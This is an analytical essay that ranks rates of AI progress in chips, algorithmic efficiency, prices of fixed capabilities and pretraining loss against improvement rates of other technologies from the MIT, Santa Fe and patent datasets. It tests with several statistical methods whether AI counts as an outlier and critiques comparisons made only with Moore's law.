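In AI, tasks that no model can complete have no growth rate, and developers train models for the tasks that people measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three measures but not on a fourth, which was based on WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on such restricted conditions. The three measures that sped up lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

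| Selection | Effect on AI's rank |
|---|---|
| Failed and stagnant technologies are missing from the datasets | Lowers its percentile but not its place from the top |
| Fast technologies that nobody measured, such as software, are missing | Raises it |
| MIT fits skip years without a record | Lowers it |
| AI tests favour tasks on which models are improving | Raises it |
| AI series use only the best or cheapest models | Raises it against the Santa Fe averages, but has little effect against the MIT records |
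| AI series start when progress is already fast | Raises it |

Most of these biases raise AI's rank. Their sizes are largely unknown, but using only record-setting models can make a large difference. In Gundlach and colleagues' price data, k was 1.53 (growth factor 4.6) for open-weight models at the price frontier and 0.19 (growth factor 1.2) for all open-weight models. Capability trends may be less sensitive to this choice. Epoch AI repeated its tests for acceleration using every main numbered release from three leading developers, including those that set no record, and reached the same conclusions.

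### Signs of faster progress

If AI progress has recently sped up, an average over several years understates the current pace. Several measures do show a change in the rate, but at different dates.

| Measure | Date of the break | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's task horizons | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's models | Late 2025 | About 2 times |
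| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's later report tested the change more thoroughly by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted the following months. On the three measures that sped up, separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning gave the best forecasts, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

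The largest break is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham for METR, analyses 13 of these models and finds that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each further doubling of compute reduces loss by less.

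These numbers can't go directly into the ranking. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a yearly fall of 0.156 in loss would count as k = 0.156 (growth factor 1.17), the same rate as cameras. But a small fall in loss can take many times more compute and bring large gains in what a model can do.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while reasoning models made rapid progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI (2026) reports for the leading models. *Measuring model capabilities for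 pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, also stresses that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads OpenAI's figures as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve. That conclusion is safer than a lasting sevenfold acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated progress at once. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent pace. Averaging nine months at the new pace with more than three years at the old one gives a fall of nearly 0.05 a year, about twice the old pace instead of seven times. The small test sample, or a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, could also have distorted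 the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts that its shape is an artefact.

Broader capability measures don't show the 2026 break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

METR's November finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is also open to interpretation. The blogger nostalgebraist replies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, that OpenAI had its own twofold speed-up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic may have reached the same stage later. The industry's best models would then have sped up only once. Another user, dprkay, redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a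 jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, also fits well.

Short records sometimes suggest the right conclusion. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR first suspected faster growth in task horizons from only six data points, and that its next update confirmed it. But even a real doubling of k can take years to establish. If k were 1.10 for four years and then 2.20 for two, the change would be only about 1.5 standard errors, given the volatility that Farmer and Lafond's line gives for the earlier rate.

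Fitting a new trend whenever the data bend is also risky. Nagy and colleagues expected two exponentials joined at a break to forecast information technology poorly, even though they fitted the past well, because if a model allows a second trend, there is no reason to rule out a third. The average over the longest available period is therefore the safer figure for ranking AI against other technologies, and the faster recent rates are better treated as an upper range until they have lasted longer.

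## Ranking the AI rates and testing for outliers

Of the four AI series that can be ranked against other technologies, three would each come first in both the MIT and the Santa Fe sets, and AI chips would come fifth in both. In the MIT data, however, only the price of a fixed capability improves fast enough to be close to an outlier among the other technologies, and even that result depends on which technologies it is compared with.

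### The combined ranking

The ranks in brackets use the low and high ends of each range.

| AI series | k | Growth factor | Range of k | Rank in MIT set | Rank in Santa Fe set | Comparable unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 0.40 | 1.49 | 0.31–0.51 | 5th (2nd–11th) | 5th (3rd–6th) | Yes |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.10 | 3.0 | 0.42–2.02 | 1st (1st–5th) | 1st (1st–5th) | Partly, since gains depend on scale |
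| Chips and algorithms combined | 1.50 | 4.5 | 0.82–2.42 | 1st | 1st (1st–2nd) | Partly, since it combines two technologies |
| Price of a fixed capability | 2.57 | 13 | 0.90–3.25 | 1st | 1st | Yes, as a lowest price |

The ranges are of different kinds. The range for chips is Epoch AI's 90 percent interval. The range for algorithmic efficiency is the one Tadepalli uses after pooling four estimates, and adding 0.40 for chips to both ends gives the range for the combined series. The range for prices covers the 90 percent intervals that Gundlach and colleagues report for two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and Mock AIME.

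Training compute and task horizons don't belong in the ranking, although either would come first in both sets. Training compute (k = 1.61, growth factor 5) grows mostly because developers spend more. Task horizons have grown at k = 1.29 (95 percent interval 1.14 to 1.56, growth factor 3.6) since 2019, but a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard.

### How far ahead the AI series are

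A rank doesn't show how far ahead a technology is. One way to measure the distance is to take the logarithm of each k in the MIT set, which makes the distribution less lopsided, and count how many standard deviations an AI series is above the mean. The logarithms of the 30 rates that Triulzi and Magee report have a mean of −1.90 and a standard deviation of 0.98, so

z = (ln k + 1.90) / 0.98

A typical domain has k = 0.15 (growth factor 1.16), and each standard deviation multiplies k by about 2.7. Algorithmic efficiency has k = 1.10, so ln k = 0.095 and z = 2.0.

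The fastest member of a group is usually well above the mean, so being above the mean isn't enough to make an AI series an outlier. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the largest of 30 draws is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The last column of the table below gives the chance that the fastest of 30 such draws would be at least as fast as each AI series.

| AI series | z, low estimate | z, central estimate | z, high estimate | Chance, central estimate |
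|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 99% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 47% |
| Chips and algorithms combined | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 24% |
| Price of a fixed capability | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 5% |

Algorithmic efficiency improves almost exactly as fast as the bell curve predicts for the fastest of 30 technologies. The combined rate is higher, but about a quarter of groups of 30 would include a technology at least that fast. Only one group in 20 would include a technology with k above 2.6 (a growth factor of 14), and the price series is just below that threshold.

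Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on science questions fell 40-fold per year (k = 3.7). This rate has z = 3.3 and a chance of 1.5 percent, but it covers only one benchmark score.

These chances are somewhat too low because 30 domains give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation. Allowing for this raises the chance for the price series from 5 percent to about 11 percent. The price series is also short, which makes its k uncertain. Lowering k by the larger of the two standard errors calculated earlier would give z = 2.3.

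### Why one bell curve is a poor model

Under the bell curve, the fastest of the 30 domains should have a k of about 1.1. The fastest is in fact optical telecommunication, at 0.651 (growth factor 1.92), only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A maximum that low would occur about 13 percent of the time, so the data don't rule out a bell curve, but the real upper tail may be thinner. If so, the test understates how unusual the AI rates are.

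The slowest domain, hybrid corn, also has a surprisingly large effect on whether AI prices count as an outlier, though it should have none. It is 2.6 standard deviations below the mean, which widens the distribution. Without it, z for the price series rises from 2.9 to 3.2, and the chance falls from 5 percent to about 2 percent.

A more basic problem is that the domains may form two groups, with most of the information technologies in the faster one. The patent-based predictions suggest a similar cluster. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, 174 of the 1,757 domains are in the computers and communications category, and 106 of these (61 percent) have a predicted rate above that of integrated circuits, compared with about 6 percent of all other domains. When a distribution combines two groups, its standard deviation partly measures the distance between them, which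 has little to do with how fast the fastest information technology should be.

AI can also be compared with information technologies alone. The MIT set has eight domains that store, transmit or process information, including the slow-improving electrical telecommunication. The next table repeats the test with these eight domains, with the 53 Santa Fe technologies and with the patent-based predictions. For the predictions, it uses the lognormal curve that the preprint fits to them.

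| | MIT set (30) | Information technologies (8) | Santa Fe set (53) | Patent predictions (1,757) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected z of the fastest | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Actual z of the fastest | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| AI chips | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Chips and algorithms combined | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Price of a fixed capability | 2.9 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

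Restricting the comparison to information technologies makes AI chips look ordinary but the other AI series look more unusual. The typical rate rises from 0.15 to 0.35 (growth factor 1.4), which brings AI closer to the mean. However, the standard deviation falls from 0.98 to 0.45, because these technologies have improved at similar rates.

Eight technologies are too few for a strong test. Electrical telecommunication accounts for much of their spread, and leaving it out raises z for algorithmic efficiency from 2.5 to 3.4. With all eight included, and allowing for the small sample size, the chance that the highest rate would be as high as the AI rate is about 17 percent for algorithmic efficiency, 7 percent for the combined rate and 2 percent for prices.

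AI looks most exceptional in the Santa Fe set, which is based on the rates in Farmer and Lafond. By the bell curve, the chance of a rate at least as high as AI's is about 4 percent for algorithmic efficiency and about one in 900 for prices. But the curve fits these data poorly too. It predicts that one or two technologies would improve at least as fast as laser diodes, and the set has five. Most of the others are chemicals that improved slowly and at similar rates, so almost any electronic technology looks extreme beside them.

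The AI rates stand out less against the patent predictions. At least 24 domains have a predicted rate above 1.10, so algorithmic efficiency would rank no higher than 25th. The price series would still rank first, but the fitted curve gives about a 40 percent chance that the fastest of 1,757 domains would be at least that fast. This is the only reference set in which AI prices are clearly unexceptional, and its highest values are the least reliable. If those values are overestimated by as much as the prediction for electronic computation was, AI prices would again be far ahead.

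### A test using only the fastest technologies

Corn and chemicals matter in these tests because the bell curve uses slow technologies to predict how fast the fastest should be. An alternative is to model only the upper tail. Suppose that, among fast technologies, the share with a rate above k falls in proportion to k^(−a). This is a Pareto tail, which thins out more slowly than the tail of a bell curve fitted to the logarithms. The chance that the fastest technology is at least r times as fast as the runner-up is then

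P = r^(−a)

whatever the number of technologies. A larger a means a thinner tail. It can be estimated as the inverse of the average logarithmic distance between the fastest few technologies and the next one down. The five fastest MIT domains, measured against the sixth, give a = 3.7. The four fastest Santa Fe technologies, measured against laser diodes in fifth place, give a = 2.1.

| AI series | Times as fast as optical telecommunication | Chance, MIT tail | Times as fast as DNA sequencing | Chance, Santa Fe tail |
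|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.7 | 14% | 1.3 | 56% |
| Chips and algorithms combined | 2.3 | 4% | 1.8 | 29% |
| Price of a fixed capability | 3.9 | 0.6% | 3.1 | 9% |

With this test, AI looks more exceptional in the MIT set than in the Santa Fe set, which is the opposite of the bell curve result. In the Santa Fe set, DNA sequencing improved much faster than the next-fastest technology, hard disks, so another large gap at the top would be less surprising.

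The estimates of a are rough because they come from only four or five technologies. Within one standard error of the MIT estimate, the chance for AI prices ranges from below 0.1 percent to about 6 percent. This is still a better test for AI than a bell curve fitted to all 30 domains, because it doesn't assume that corn or electric motors contain information about the upper tail. On this evidence, algorithmic efficiency isn't an outlier in either set. The price series is probably an outlier in the MIT set, but the Santa Fe result is less clear.

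### Which choice changes the result most

The next table shows how much difference each choice can make. Except in the dataset row, z comes from the MIT set.

| Choice | Lower result | Higher result | Difference in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI series | Chips, k = 0.40 | Price of a fixed capability, k = 2.57 | 1.9 |
| Dataset, for AI prices | All MIT domains, z = 2.9 | Information technologies only, z = 4.4 | 1.5 |
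| Unit | Training compute per dollar, k = 0.40 | Total training compute, k = 1.61 | 1.4 |
| Window, for chips | 2023 to 2024, k = 0.21 | 2024 to 2025, k = 0.65 | 1.2 |
| Window, for AI prices | Two years after a score was new, k = 1.55 | Just after a model first reached it, k = 4.32 | 1.0 |

Whether AI is an outlier depends mostly on which AI series is used. The rate for AI chips isn't an outlier in any reference set, even at the high end of its range, while the price series is near or beyond the outlier limit in every set of measured rates.

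The choice of dataset can affect the result for a given series more than the table suggests, because a larger set also has a higher expected maximum. If rates follow a bell curve, the chance that a set would include a rate as high as that of AI prices rises from about one in 900 for the Santa Fe set to 5 percent for the MIT set and 40 percent for the patent predictions. Better measurements of ordinary software would therefore do more to settle whether AI is an outlier than another few months of AI data.

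The window can also change the result for prices. The price of a two-year-old capability falls at k = 1.55 (growth factor 4.7), a rate with a 22 percent chance in the MIT test. The price of a newly reached capability falls at k = 4.32 (growth factor 75), which has a chance of about 1 percent. The unit matters only if someone ranks total training compute against rates per dollar.

### Moore's law as the only yardstick

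Most published comparisons of AI with other technologies use only Moore's law. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) chart the doubling times of 12 AI metrics against Moore's law, which they take as a doubling about every two years (k = 0.35, annual growth factor 1.41). Nine of the 12 metrics grew faster. O'Neill and colleagues describe AI's growth as "far exceeding the pace of traditional technological advancement".

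| Metric | Doubling time in months | k | Growth factor | What grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model to score over 60% on MMLU | 3.3 | 2.52 | 12 | Efficiency (the size halves) |
| Training compute | 5.3 | 1.57 | 4.8 | Mostly spending |
| Task length at 80% success | 6.8 | 1.22 | 3.4 | Capability, in an uncertain unit |
| NVIDIA computing power installed | 9.8 | 0.85 | 2.3 | Mostly spending |
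| Private investment in generative AI | 11.3 | 0.74 | 2.1 | Spending |
| Energy efficiency of AI hardware | 22.7 | 0.37 | 1.44 | Efficiency |
| AI patents granted | 30.4 | 0.27 | 1.32 | Number of patents |

Of the 12 metrics, only model size, task length and energy efficiency measure what AI can do or how efficiently it does it. The rest count computing power, parameters, money, companies, patents or robots, all of which can grow without the technology improving.

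Results for the three relevant metrics are mixed. The rate for model size is very high, but it is based on five observations and has a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 3.3. Energy efficiency has improved at about the rate of Moore's law, and the interval for its rate of improvement includes slower growth than that.

O'Neill and colleagues filtered the 298 variables in their database down to 158, then chose the 12 metrics from those. One filter required a positive doubling time, which removed any variable that shrank. The chart therefore can't show what share of AI measures outpace Moore's law.

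They also extrapolate task lengths to predict that AI will be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. If a task's difficulty grows only with the square root of its length, the same forecast makes AI about 70 times more capable.

Even with better metrics, an AI rate above Moore's law could still be lower than the rates of several other technologies. A rate of 0.35 would rank ninth in the MIT set and sixth in the Santa Fe set. Comparing AI with Moore's law alone also gives no measure of spread, which is needed to tell a new leader from an outlier.

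Moore's law has several versions as well. Which one an author chooses can nearly double AI's apparent lead.

| Version of Moore's law | k | Growth factor | Algorithmic efficiency compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 0.35 | 1.41 | 3.2 times as fast |
| 1.5 times per year | 0.41 | 1.5 | 2.7 times as fast |
| Doubling every 18 months | 0.46 | 1.59 | 2.4 times as fast |
| Nordhaus's computing per dollar after 1980 | 0.64 | 1.90 | 1.7 times as fast |

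Genewein and colleagues use the second version when they describe a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency as about twice the rate of Moore's law, apparently because three is twice 1.5. Converting both factors to k gives a ratio of 2.7, so here the mixed units understate AI's lead.

Moore's law is more useful as an assumption in a model than as evidence that AI is exceptional. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) calculates how quickly AI models' errors would fall if efficiency doubled every two years, and compares this with the 16-month doubling (k = 0.52, annual growth factor 1.68) that OpenAI found for image recognition. The paper warns that Moore's law worked partly because it helped the chip industry coordinate, and that AI need not follow a single settled rate.

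Comparing AI with only one technology can also make its progress look slower than it is. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Moore's law would give a 32-fold gain in ten years, while better algorithms may have given small training runs only a 20-fold gain over a similar period. That algorithmic rate, k = 0.27 (growth factor 1.31), is still higher than the rates of 18 of the 30 MIT domains, including batteries, solar power and aircraft.
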